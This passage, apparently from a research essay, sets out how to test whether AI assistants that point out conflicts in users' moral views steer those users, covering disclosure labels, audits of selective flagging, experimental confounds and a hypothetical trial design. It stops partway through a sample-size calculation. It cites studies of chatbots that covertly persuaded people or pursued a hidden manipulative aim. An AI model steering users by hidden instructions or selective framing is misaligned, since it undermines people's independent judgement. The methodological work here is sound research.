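If users can't detect a model's influence, one safeguard is to tell them about it, but the effect depends on what they are told. Telling them only that an AI wrote a text seems to make almost no difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

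The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their support rose about as much as that of people who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). The label is therefore unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the effect. The researchers chose policies on which few people hold firm opinions. Anyone using an assistant already knows it is an AI, so labeling a flag as AI-written would add even less.

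Telling people which way the model leans reduces its influence more than telling them only that it may be biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 talk with 2,144 Americans and try to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Before the conversation, some read a warning that the model's training data favoured the opposing political party. The stronger of two such warnings reduced the change in belief by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), and the milder one by 23%. Both reduced it significantly more than a notice that AI models can be biased which didn't specify a direction. People who got the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, so they seem to have resisted the model rather than ignored it.

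The warning left most of the persuasive effect intact. A disclosure that reduced drift by the same proportion would shrink a 20-point gap to about 14 points. The warning also weakened corrections that agreed with the consensus among economists, so it didn't help people distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Similarly, a user who is told that her assistant leans against eating meat may discount a true statement about how chickens live.

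Warnings about mistakes can also help. In medical experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people followed fewer of an AI's incorrect suggestions, and took on less of its bias, when researchers presented its error rate as a risk of error rather than as accuracy. But nobody can calculate an error rate for views about buying chicken, because there is no agreed way to show that such a view is wrong, as there can be for a medical suggestion.

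None of these experiments tested the kind of disclosure used in a safeguarded flag, which is closer to "I wouldn't buy the chicken, but plenty of people disagree." This disclosure might work like the partisan warning, because it tells the user the direction of the model's view. But it doesn't suggest hostility, and a user who likes the assistant might simply copy its answer. Only measuring the gap between versions can show which happens. If disclosure widens the gap, it is spreading the model's view, even if the disclosure is honest.

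### Selective flagging

An assistant can also steer people by choosing which conflicts to raise. Suppose the user has written, besides her remarks about chicken, that nobody should judge what other people eat, and that she told her brother off for ordering veal. Thinking about the chicken conflict may lead her to eat less meat, while thinking about the conflict involving her brother may make her more relaxed about meat. An assistant that raises every conflict like the first and none like the second could turn her against meat over a few months, even if it words each flag neutrally and names all four resolutions. Rahman and colleagues make a related point about thinking partners, which leave the decision to the user but still select which considerations to raise and how much attention each gets.

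Comparing two versions that raise the same conflict can't detect this, because the researchers have made the selection themselves. They could instead let each version choose its own conflicts and measure users' attitudes to meat in general at the end. They can also audit the selection without any users:

1. Collect conflicts about meat and have people who have not talked to the assistant resolve them, to find out which conflicts tend to make people stricter and which tend to make them more relaxed.
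2. Have readers who don't know the purpose of the audit, some of whom eat meat and some of whom don't, rate how obvious and how serious each conflict is.
3. Pair conflicts that have similar ratings but lean in opposite directions, and write each pair into an invented user's messages.
4. Give each set of messages to the assistant several times, and record which conflicts it raises and in what order.
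5. Repeat the test with a version of the assistant that holds the opposite view.

Suppose the assistant raises a conflict that leans against eating meat in 70% of runs, and the matching conflict that leans the other way in 40%. If the figures reverse when the model's view is reversed, that view is determining which conflicts the assistant raises. If they stay the same, the assistant may just be better at spotting one kind of conflict, although users would still get an unbalanced set of conflicts.

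Invented users are simpler than real ones, so auditors should also sample real conversations, with permission, have readers list every conflict they can find, and compare that list with the conflicts the assistant raised. An imbalance can be justified, since a conflict about animal suffering may deserve more attention than one about a rude remark at dinner, but the company should be able to defend it. As a simple safeguard, the assistant can show the user short descriptions of the conflicts it has found and let her pick one or none.

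### What if the model is right?

Users may move toward the model's view because it is correct and the model explains it well. We don't usually think a student has lost her autonomy when she comes to agree with a good teacher. Some evidence supports this more charitable reading. Shen and colleagues cite work by Hewitt and others, who found that language models moved people's political opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue before answering.

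Randomising the model's view answers part of this objection. The two versions have opposite views about the same chicken, so they can't both be right. If users' conclusions depended only on which view was correct, they would be the same with either version. A 20-point gap therefore means some users' conclusions depended on which view the researchers assigned.

Those users may have been rational. A user who hears three good arguments against buying chicken and none in favour may respond sensibly to them. But the instructions determined which side she heard, and that counts against her independence even if every argument was sound, as it did with the covert moral-persuasion chatbot. Someone who judges autonomy only by whether people respond to reasons will want to know whether the arguments were honest and whether the user could easily have found the other side.

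If one version of the assistant tells users how factory-farmed chickens live and the other leaves it out, part of the gap between the two groups may come from users learning something true. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants drifted toward the model's position in this way, and most people would call that a benefit. To separate this effect from others, researchers can give everyone the same accurate fact sheet before the conversation. Any remaining gap is then more likely to come from how the assistant weighed the facts or how much users deferred to it than from better information.

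A group that talks to a version with no view can show whether one side is more persuasive. Suppose 42 of 100 users in that group resolve in favour of the principle, compared with 60 of 100 who talk to the version that opposes buying chicken and 40 of 100 who talk to the other version. The version that opposes buying chicken then produced nearly all of the drift. It may have had better arguments, and may also have benefited from guilt, which is easier to arouse in someone who buys chicken than in someone who doesn't.

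Random assignment shows roughly how many users the model influenced, but not which ones. A model instructed to hold a view may also argue for it more clumsily or more eagerly than one that acquired the view in training. And comparing versions can't detect influence that they share. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not differ significantly from one another, so comparing only those three would not have revealed the shift. It was detectable because a fourth group read a text instead of talking to an assistant.

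## Confounds in comparing safeguarded and plain conversations

Random assignment makes two groups of users alike before they talk to the assistant, but they can still differ afterwards for reasons that have little to do with autonomy, for instance because one version of the assistant is wordier or friendlier. Researchers call such an alternative explanation a confound. Some confounds come from the conversations, and others from how researchers select users, question them and analyse their answers.

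### Comparing only the users who changed their minds

Suppose 40% of users change their view about chicken after a plain flag, and 70% of those users later endorse the change. After a safeguarded flag, only 20% change their view, but 85% of those users endorse the change. (All figures about chicken here and below are invented.) The endorsement rate may be higher only because the safeguarded flag persuaded fewer people, not because the safeguards made people happier with their changes of mind.

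Suppose that 20 of every 100 users would change after either a plain or a safeguarded flag, and 17 of them would later approve of the change. Another 20 would change only after a plain flag, and 11 of them would approve. The approval rate among users who changed is then 70% (28 of 40) for plain flags and 85% (17 of 20) for safeguarded flags. The safeguarded rate is higher because it leaves out the second group, who are less likely to approve, and not because safeguards make anyone feel better about a change.

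Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show how badly this kind of comparison can go wrong. They gave 1,234 people a short biography of a judge on Colorado's supreme court. Some also learned that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. On average, this lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, as one might expect in a sample that leaned Democratic. But among people who thought the judge's politics were close to their own, support rose by 0.26 points.

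The rise is an artefact. Hearing about Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after hearing this were more conservative than those who felt close to her without hearing it. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, but Montgomery and colleagues deliberately undid this, as a demonstration, by selecting people based on an opinion that the treatment had changed. They also found that 35 of 75 experimental articles in leading political science journals had selected participants or adjusted results in a similar way.

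Coppock (2019) discusses a case closer to comparing users who changed. Researchers emailed election officials under Latino and non-Latino white names to ask about voting rules. Officials answered 64.8% of the emails with Latino names and 70.5% of the others. The researchers then compared how friendly the answers were. If the least friendly officials ignored emails with Latino names, the remaining answers would make officials seem friendlier to Latinos than they were.

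The remedy is to divide by everyone the study randomised. For the chicken example, this gives:

| Out of every 100 users | Plain flag | Safeguarded flag |
|---|---|---|
| Changed and endorse it | 28 | 17 |
| Changed and don't endorse it | 12 | 3 |
| Didn't change | 60 | 80 |

Safeguards reduce unendorsed change, the harm they are meant to prevent, from 12% to 3%. They also reduce endorsed change from 28% to 17%, so 11 fewer users in every hundred reach a view they would have been glad to hold. An assistant that never pointed out a conflict would score best in a study that reported only unendorsed change, while reporting only endorsed change would favor an assistant that persuaded as many people as possible, provided that enough of them came to like the result.

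One way to weigh the two is to ask what would happen if the assistant used plain flags half as often. If nobody changes without a flag, 14% of users would then make a change they endorse and 6% a change they don't. The safeguarded assistant does better on both counts, with 17% and 3%, so its safeguards achieve more than the easier step of raising fewer conflicts would.

The same mistake can also be less obvious. Researchers might drop users who didn't notice the safeguards, study only those who agreed to look at the conflict, or adjust for how much pressure users felt. Noticing, agreeing and feeling pressure may each depend on which version of the assistant the user got, so the main comparison should include every user and leave out such adjustments.

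### Regression to the mean

When people rate something twice, those who gave an extreme rating the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time. A rating reflects a person's settled view plus a certain amount of chance, such as her mood or how she read the question. Someone with a very high rating is more likely than not to have had chance push it up, and chance probably won't push as hard the next time. If the average and spread of ratings stay the same, the expected second rating is:

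expected second rating = mean + retest correlation × (first rating − mean)

The retest correlation measures how well people's first ratings predict their second ones. On a scale from 1 to 9 with a mean rating of 5 and a retest correlation of 0.8, people who first answer 8 have an expected second rating of 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 7.4. If they talked to a chatbot between the two ratings and it had no effect, it would still seem to have lowered their ratings by 0.6 points.

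Moral judgments may be less stable than that. In *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), people judged whether someone should act in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The retest correlation was 0.66, which would bring the expected second rating in the example down to about 7.0. On average, 49% of ratings changed, and in 14% of cases people made a judgment on one occasion that they didn't make on the other. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that two other kinds of moral judgment were about equally stable, and that reasoned changes of mind could not easily explain the changes in judgment.

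This is a problem for a study of inconsistencies, because a researcher who selects users with conflicting answers will include some who just answered carelessly. Suppose that 200 people in a sample of 1,000 really hold both views about chicken, and 800 don't. By mistake, 10% of the 800 give conflicting answers, and 20% of the 200 give consistent ones. The researcher then selects 240 people as inconsistent, and 80 of them, a third, have no conflict to resolve. If everyone answers again a week later with the same error rates, 72 of the 80 will look consistent, and so will 32 of the other 160. This means 43% of the group will appear to have resolved a conflict, although nobody mentioned one to them.

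If the study randomises these 240 people, both groups will contain about the same number of careless answers, so they won't favour either group. But the apparent resolutions will make a real difference harder to see, and a comparison of users' answers before and after the conversation will be badly wrong. A group that gets no flag shows how much answers change without one. Researchers can also ask the screening questions twice, a week apart, and admit only people whose answers conflict both times. In the example, that would leave 136 people, only 8 of whom don't really hold both views.

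Regression to the mean is a worse problem if the chatbot always pushes ratings toward the midpoint, as the covert moral-persuasion chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* did. Teng and colleagues therefore split the control conversations by first rating and compared persuaded participants with controls who had started on the same side of the midpoint. Only the persuaded participants' ratings changed significantly over the five-minute conversation, so regression is a poor explanation of the immediate effect.

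Regression complicates the claim that the effect lasted in full. Over the next two weeks, controls who had started above 5 lowered their ratings significantly, while the ratings of participants whom the chatbot had argued toward leniency held steady. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank, though Teng and colleagues take the steady ratings as evidence of lasting persuasion. We would expect steady ratings if some of the persuasion wore off while regression pulled the ratings further down. The retention ratio of 1.0 for leniency comes from subtracting the drift in all control conversations, whose average rating began at 5.6 and so had little room to regress. The ratio would be lower if the comparison used only controls who also started high.

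The study's overall index of persuasion has a related flaw. In the persuasion conversations, movement in the chatbot's direction counted as positive, so regression to the mean raised the score. In the control conversations, only a rise counted as positive, so regression in people with high ratings cancelled regression in people with low ones. Researchers could have avoided this by scoring each control conversation by movement in the direction the chatbot would have argued. Better still, a study can choose the direction at random for every user, regardless of their first rating.

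### Questions that change people

Screening users twice has a drawback, because asking people about something can change what they do. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with a study in which 14% of students who had not been asked about their intentions said they had exercised, compared with 26% of those who had answered such questions two months earlier.

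That example is unusually striking. Wood and colleagues combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of d = 0.24. The effect was larger among students and for behaviour that is easy or socially desirable. They found little support for any of the main explanations, including the theory that questions work by making people uncomfortable about past failures. So researchers can't assume that a gentle question is harmless.

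An effect of 0.24 is about as large as one might hope to get from safeguards. A user who answers "How often do you intend to buy factory-farmed chicken this month?" may buy less of it even if the assistant never brings it up. Most of this effect cancels out in the comparison if both groups answer the same questions, but a safeguarded assistant asks several that a plain one does not. The questions can also reveal an inconsistency before the assistant points it out. A user who rates a principle about animal suffering and then rates chicken on the same page may notice the conflict, leaving little for either version of the assistant to add.

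Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, measured how much asking for people's opinions before an experiment, as well as after, changes the results. They repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 Americans and randomised whether people answered the main question beforehand. Doing so made the effects consistently but only slightly smaller. People may want to stick to their first answer, or the first question may have made them think about the issue.

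Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking beforehand in most cases, because it makes estimates much more precise. According to earlier work they cite, a study that asks only afterwards needs about 1,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 standard deviations, while one that asks both before and afterwards needs between 200 and 600. Studies of flags also need to ask beforehand because nobody can point out a conflict between views the user hasn't expressed. Researchers can mix the opening questions with unrelated ones and ask them some days before the conversation. Afterwards, they can compare the shopping of everyone in the study with that of a few randomly chosen people who never answered a question about food.

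Asking users whether they have changed their minds would not reliably replace the first measurement. In one of the earlier experiments, with 965 students, many of those whose answers had changed said their opinions had stayed the same.

### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants may work out what a study is testing and try to help, a distortion researchers call a demand effect. A user who hears "You don't have to decide now, or at all" could reasonably guess that the researchers hope she will feel free, and oblige them by rating the pressure as low.

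*A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately told participants, or strongly hinted, what they expected. On average, people's responses moved toward the expectation by g = 0.21, where g is a standardised difference much like d. But the effect varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly range from a large shift toward the expectation (0.89) to a moderate shift away from it (−0.46).

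Experiments in online surveys have been more reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them the purpose or the hypothesis didn't change the results. Even paying people to respond as the researchers expected had no detectable effect on average, although it did in some of the experiments. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* is closer to a study of flags, because its experiments included a moral dilemma and an attempt to change people's attitudes to a group. The 2,254 participants believed what the researchers told them about the hypothesis, but this belief made no detectable difference to their judgments or attitudes.

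Mummolo and Peterson think surveys resist demand effects partly because each participant sees only one version and never meets a researcher. By that reasoning, a study is more vulnerable to demand effects if users try both versions of an assistant, or if they rate the same act just before and just after talking about it, several times in a row, as they did with the covert moral-persuasion chatbot. Teng and colleagues did take a sensible precaution to keep participants from worrying about being judged. The conversations were in Chinese, and the experimenter told participants that she or he couldn't understand it.

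For flags, the more serious risk is that the two versions suggest different expectations. "How do you square them?" implies that users ought to have an answer, and the safeguarded version implies that they needn't. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested an extreme case of this in four economic comparisons. They told some participants that choosing a higher number than usual would do the researchers a favour, and asked others for a lower one. Opposite requests in the two groups never eliminated or reversed a real difference, but in large online samples they could produce a difference where none existed. A big trial might therefore find that safeguards have a small effect on felt pressure even if they have none.

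Researchers can estimate how much demand could affect the results by deliberately telling participants what response they expect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) used this method in 11 standard tasks, and the resulting bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In a study of flags, researchers could tell a random subset of plain-flag users, "We expect you to feel free," and a random subset of safeguarded users, "We expect you to feel pressured." If the safeguarded subset still reports less pressure than the plain-flag subset, demand is unlikely to be the reason. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that a good design normally makes such tests unnecessary.

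None of this rules out answers meant to look good. Mummolo and Peterson treat that as a separate problem, since someone can want to seem consistent without knowing the hypothesis. Few people enjoy telling a researcher that they contradict themselves and don't mind. To avoid embarrassment, a user might say she has given up chicken, or invent a distinction she doesn't believe in. Others will be polite about an assistant that was polite to them, which favours the safeguarded version.

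Researchers can make it easier for users to be honest by mentioning on the form that most people hold some views that don't fit together. They can also ask about events instead of impressions, with questions such as "Did the assistant ask again after you said you didn't want to decide?" Grocery receipts are better evidence than answers obtained either way, if users are willing to share them.

### Users who don't come back

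Measuring endorsement and durability takes weeks, and some users will drop out before it ends. If the plain flag annoyed people, the most annoyed may ignore the follow-up email, which would make the plain version look better than it is. Montgomery and colleagues cite research showing that many online experiments lose significantly more people from some groups than from others.

In the covert moral-persuasion experiment, Teng and colleagues lost six of their 53 participants despite emailing, messaging and telephoning them. They compared the six with those who stayed and found no significant differences in age, gender or first ratings. This check is worth doing, but a comparison with only six people will miss most differences. It also doesn't directly show how those six would have rated the acts two weeks later, which is what matters.

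Researchers can use worst-case bounds to avoid guessing about missing users' outcomes. They first assume that everyone missing from one group had a bad outcome and everyone missing from the other had a good one, then swap the assumptions. Suppose a study assigns 200 users to each version and loses 40 from the plain group and 20 from the safeguarded group. Among those who return, 19 in the plain group and 5 in the safeguarded group report a change they don't endorse.

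- If none of the 40 missing plain-flag users had an unendorsed change, the share in that group is 19/200, or 9.5%. If all of them did, it is 59/200, or 29.5%.
- For the safeguarded group, the share is between 5/200, or 2.5%, and 25/200, or 12.5%.

The safeguards may therefore have reduced unendorsed change by as much as 27 percentage points (29.5 − 2.5), or increased it by as much as 3 (12.5 − 9.5). These bounds are 30 points apart, which is the sum of the two dropout rates (20% + 10%). If researchers want bounds no more than 10 points apart, they can lose only about 5% of each group. The bounds don't include sampling error, so the true uncertainty is wider.

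Researchers can narrow the bounds with information about the missing users. Everyone answers a question about chicken straight after the conversation. Suppose 16 of the 40 missing plain-flag users and 4 of the 20 missing safeguarded users had changed their view by then. If nobody else who dropped out changed later, the share is between 9.5% and 17.5% in the plain group and between 2.5% and 4.5% in the safeguarded group, so the reduction is between 5 and 15 points. This assumption is questionable because safeguards encourage people to take their time, so a study should report both sets of bounds. It is better to lose fewer people, for example by keeping the follow-up short and paying well for it.

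### Whether users got the version they were assigned

A language model instructed to use safeguards won't always use them. Nepal and colleagues found in their audit that the career-reflection agent seldom challenged users, even though it was instructed to. The opposite failure is just as likely when a model flags an inconsistency. Developers train assistants to be considerate, so the plain version may add "but that's entirely up to you" without being asked. If both versions behave alike, researchers will find that safeguards make no difference, even though they have hardly tested them.

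Readers who don't know which version a user got should check the transcripts to see whether the assistant asked permission before revealing the conflict, named all four resolutions, and stopped if the user declined. They should also look for these safeguards in the plain conversations, and for anything that went wrong. In the covert moral-persuasion experiment, participants spoke and software transcribed what they said. They could press a key whenever the chatbot seemed to have misunderstood them, which is an easy way to find failures that an outside reader might miss.

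Excluding conversations that didn't match their assigned group would bring back the problem with comparing users who changed, because an assistant may be more likely to drop its safeguards with argumentative users. Researchers can instead compare the groups as assigned, then adjust for how often the safeguards appeared in each. Suppose 70% of safeguarded conversations and 20% of plain ones contain the safeguards. If unendorsed change is 5 points lower in the safeguarded group, the safeguards lower it by about 5 / (0.7 − 0.2) = 10 points among users who got them only because of their assignment. This adjustment is valid only if assignment affects users solely through the safeguards, and it treats each conversation as either having the safeguards or not.

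Researchers can prevent much of this trouble by writing the flag in advance, inserting the user's own two statements, and letting the model take over only when she replies. The model also shouldn't control anything the study randomises. In the covert moral-persuasion experiment, the instructions told the chatbot to pick a direction at random when a participant rated an act at exactly 5, and Teng and colleagues checked the recordings afterwards to see which it had picked. A model that chooses during a conversation may be influenced by what the participant has just said. It would then argue for the side she already leaned toward and get credit for persuading her.

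### Length, warmth and the importance of the topic

A safeguarded flag has more words than a plain one, and asking permission adds a turn. Users therefore spend longer on the conflict, which might be why they think of a distinction or feel less rushed. If the safeguards work by giving users more time, that time is part of their effect, but a plain flag followed by a minute's pause might work as well. To test whether time alone explains the difference, researchers can add a version with the same length and number of turns as the safeguarded one that fills the extra space with something else, such as a description of how supermarkets label chicken. They shouldn't adjust for how long each user talked, because the version affects that.

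Warmth needs a similar control, since "Would you like to look at them?" is kinder than "How do you square them?" A warm plain flag could begin, "You've clearly thought about this," and then go straight to the conflict. If it scores as well as the safeguarded flag, the safeguarded flag's ratings probably reflect its warmth rather than its safeguards. A finding that users liked two assistants about equally is only partly reassuring, because a small study can easily miss a difference in liking.

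How much a topic matters to users can also change the results. Someone who has never thought about chickens may be glad of any nudge, while someone who left a religion over its rules on eating animals will not want a chatbot to reopen the subject. Random assignment spreads such people evenly across the groups. But a trial on a single topic could make safeguards look useless because hardly any participants cared about that topic. Trials should therefore include several topics, from trivial to serious.

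To find out whether safeguards work better on topics that users care about, researchers have to ask users how much they care, and asking either before or after the conversation can bias the results. If they ask afterwards, the conversation may have changed the answer, so they would be grouping users by something the treatment affected. If they ask beforehand, the question may make users take the topic more seriously. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off. Asking several days earlier helps, although Blackwell and colleagues mention evidence that some effects of earlier questions last for weeks. Researchers can also randomise whether users answer before or after the conversation and test whether the timing matters.

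### False flags

Sometimes an assistant will claim to find an inconsistency where there is none. Suppose a user says that people should keep their promises, and later mentions that she cancelled lunch with a friend to take her son to hospital. Hardly anyone thinks a promise to have lunch still holds in that situation. An assistant that tells her that her action conflicts with her principle is mistaken, and she would be right to say so.

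False flags can bias a comparison if one version produces more of them. Instructions to ask permission and list resolutions might make a model more careful about which conflicts it raises, or distract it so that it raises worse ones. Users would then respond to different conflicts as well as to different safeguards. To prevent this, researchers should choose each user's conflict before they randomise her, and have several people judge whether it is real. The judges won't always agree, since even the two statements about chicken conflict only if one accepts further premises. It therefore makes sense to have them rate the strength of a conflict instead of voting yes or no.

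Researchers can also use false flags, in which the assistant tells some randomly chosen users that two compatible statements conflict. Anyone who gives up a view as a result has responded to the accusation rather than to a real inconsistency. This helps show whether safeguards simply make the assistant less persuasive. Suppose plain flags change the minds of 40% of users when the conflict is real and 16% when it is false. Safeguards that cut these figures to 20% and 8% have only made flags less persuasive. Safeguards that cut them to 35% and 4% have helped users tell a real conflict from a false one, which is much closer to what autonomy requires.

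Flagging conflicts that don't exist deceives people about their own views, and some of them will believe the false flags. Researchers should therefore keep these flags to minor matters and correct them at the end of the session. They could then not follow these users for a month, but the main purpose of the false flags is to see what people do at the time.

### Choosing a control

Besides the plain flag, a study can include a control group that gets no flag, or gets it in another form, to measure the effect of flagging itself. There are four main options:

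| Control | What its users do | How it differs from a plain flag |
|---|---|---|
| Static form | Read their two statements side by side and write a response | Nobody replies |
| Neutral chat | Talk to the same assistant about something else | No flag, and usually no thought about the topic |
| Human interlocutor | Get the flag from a person, by text | The other party is a person |
| No contact | Only fill in the surveys | No conversation at all |

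Comparing the assistant with a static form tests whether the assistant's ability to reply matters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* made a similar comparison, in which some participants talked with a model and others read a single message written by a model. The form should flag the inconsistency in the same words as the assistant's opening message. If as many users change their minds after the form as after the conversation, the conversation adds little persuasion, and the main remaining worry would be an assistant that pesters people. The form can also include the four resolutions and a note that users don't have to decide, which tests those safeguards without the risk that a model will omit them.

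A neutral chat controls for the length of the conversation and for the effect of talking with an AI. In the covert moral-persuasion experiment, both kinds of conversation lasted five minutes and used the same model, which was instructed to be respectful and to keep ending with a question. But the neutral ones were about things like pets, so they couldn't control for the effect of just thinking about the act. For the chicken example, a better neutral chat would be about how people choose what to cook, or even about poultry farming, as long as the assistant never brings up the user's own statements.

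Comparisons with a human interlocutor are harder to interpret. People type more slowly than a model and write far less, as the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did, and some are more tactful than others. If users feel less pressure from a person, any of these differences could be the reason. Having the person send the assistant's exact words at the assistant's speed would remove them, but the comparison would then test only the effect of users' beliefs about who is writing. That effect is interesting to psychologists but of little use to someone designing safeguards. A human comparison is more useful if the practical choice is between an assistant and, say, a counsellor, and then the counsellor should work as counsellors normally do.

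A no-contact group shows how many people would have changed anyway, because of regression to the mean, a documentary about farming or a rise in the price of chicken. It is cheap, and it may do almost as well as a neutral chat. *Hawthorne Control Procedures in Educational Experiments* (Adair, Sharpe and Huynh, 1989) is a meta-analysis of 86 education studies that had given their control groups special attention, an activity related to the task, or the knowledge that they were in an experiment. It found no evidence that these groups did any differently from groups that got nothing. But pupils in a classroom already get plenty of attention, so a few extra minutes may matter less to them than a chat does to someone alone with a phone. A study with a large no-contact group could include a small neutral-chat group to check whether chatting itself has an effect.

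## A worked trial that combines the measures

The design below illustrates how researchers could use all of these measures in one trial of safeguarded flags. Nobody has run this trial, and the results it assumes are invented.

### Arms and timetable

Each user in the trial holds one of six pairs of views and practices that seem to conflict. The first is objecting to animal suffering for minor pleasures while buying cheap factory-farmed chicken. The others are:

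- thinking that people should fly less, and flying away for short weekends;
- thinking that teenagers deserve privacy, and reading a son's messages;
- objecting to sweatshops, and buying very cheap clothes;
- wanting every child to have the same chances, and paying for a private tutor;
- thinking that lying is wrong, and praising presents one dislikes.

Reasonable people disagree about all six, so researchers can assign the assistant either view without making it recommend something most people consider harmful. Using several conflicts also makes recruitment easier. In the earlier screening example, 136 of 1,000 people twice gave conflicting answers about chicken. If all six conflicts are that common and occur independently, about 58% of people (1 − 0.864⁶) will have at least one.

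A computer assigns each user to one of four arms:

| Arm | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Neutral chat | A conversation about the general topic, such as how people choose what to cook, that never mentions her two statements |
| Static form | Her two statements, the wording of the plain flag and a box for her response |
| Plain flag | The same wording from an assistant, which then replies to her |
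| Safeguarded flag | The same conflict from an assistant that uses all five safeguards |

The static form has a precedent in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 participants. The control group read information cards instead of talking to a model.

In both flag arms, the computer also assigns the assistant one of two opposite views to hold but not promote. This makes six groups, two for each kind of flag and one for each control.

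| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Users answer questions about the six conflicts, mixed with unrelated ones |
| Day 8 | They answer again, and researchers keep those whose answers conflict both times |
| Day 11 | Users have the conversation or fill in the form, write down their resolution, and rate pressure and autonomy support |
| Two weeks later | They report their view, their habits, any regret and whether they are glad of their view |
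| Three months later | They answer the same questions, then read the transcript and the assistant's instructions, and say whether they accept how it influenced them |

Users don't see the transcript at two weeks, because rereading it would amount to a second flag.

### The primary outcome

The trial's primary outcome, the one result by which researchers agree in advance to judge it, is the share of all randomised users who show unendorsed change at three months. A user shows unendorsed change if she has given up one of the conflicting views or narrowed it with a new distinction, and does not accept how the change came about after seeing the transcript and the instructions.

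With this outcome, researchers don't have to decide who is right about chicken, because the user judges the change herself. It can also detect more than one kind of failure, since she may object to the assistant's nagging or to instructions she knew nothing about. A measure of felt pressure would miss the hidden instructions, and a retention ratio would be a poor choice because neither a high nor a low value is clearly good.

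Someone who understands autonomy as independence from another's will might still prefer drift as the primary outcome, since an influence can also produce the user's approval of it. That is a good reason to make drift the main secondary outcome, but not the primary one. Drift shows that the model's view affected users' conclusions, but not whether any of them would object to that influence.

Researchers should report endorsed change next to unendorsed change, and say before the trial how large a loss of endorsed change they would accept.

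### Three ways to combine the measures

A weighted index turns each measure into a score and averages the scores. It uses all the data, gives a company one number with which to compare assistants, and makes researchers say openly how much each measure matters. But the choice of weights can decide the result. Suppose two assistants have these scores out of 10:

| | Freedom from pressure | Independence from the model's view | Later approval | Index with equal weights | Index with half the weight on pressure |
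|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Assistant B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Assistant B does better on the index with equal weights, and Assistant A does better if pressure counts for half. Choosing the weights means choosing between notions of autonomy, which data can't settle. The index also lets Assistant A's pleasantness offset its steering of users. Drift is a difference between groups, so individual users have no drift score and researchers can calculate the index only for a whole arm of the trial.

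The second method counts a user as a failure if anything serious went wrong, such as an unendorsed change or a pressure rating of 6 or 7 out of 7, so nothing can compensate for a serious harm. Medical trials often combine outcomes this way. *Are component endpoints equal?* explains that this gives researchers more events to count, so the trial can be smaller and cheaper. According to *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research*, a combined outcome is easy to interpret only if its components matter equally to patients, occur about equally often and respond similarly to treatment.

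Pressure and unendorsed change probably fail all three conditions. Suppose 30% of users report high pressure after either flag, while safeguards cut unendorsed change from 12% to 3%. If the two failures are independent, the share of users with at least one falls only from 38.4% to 32.1%. Detecting that difference takes about 900 users per arm, compared with 131 for unendorsed change alone. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* describes the same problem in medicine, where the most frequent component can drive the result even if it isn't the most important. The rule also counts a fair but uncomfortable challenge as a failure.

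Researchers would reject many good safeguards if they applied the rule to the safeguards instead of to users and approved only those that did significantly better on every measure. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit on each of four independent measures, it has only a 41% chance of detecting all four (0.8⁴).

The third method is to report each measure separately, as a profile without a total. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) shows what a total can hide. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim for advice, and about half of them saw labels that identified its manipulative tactics. People who saw the labels moved 3.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's aim, compared with 15.3 points for the others. The labels reduced trust in the chatbot's intentions (d = 0.84) more than they reduced people's intention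 to act on its advice (d = 0.52). Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that studies should separate outcomes such as recognising manipulation, adjusting trust and resisting belief change.

A profile doesn't settle which assistant a company should release, and it lets researchers emphasise whichever measure came out best. Naming a primary outcome in advance largely prevents the second problem, so a profile with one primary outcome seems the best of the three methods. Researchers can add a count of clear breaches, such as misquoting the user or asking again after she has declined. These need no weighting, because hardly anyone would defend them.

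### How many users the trial needs

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expect, which they call 80% power. For a comparison of two percentages at the usual 5% significance level, the number of users per arm is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If unendorsed change is 12% after a plain flag and 3% after a safeguarded one, as in the earlier example, then:

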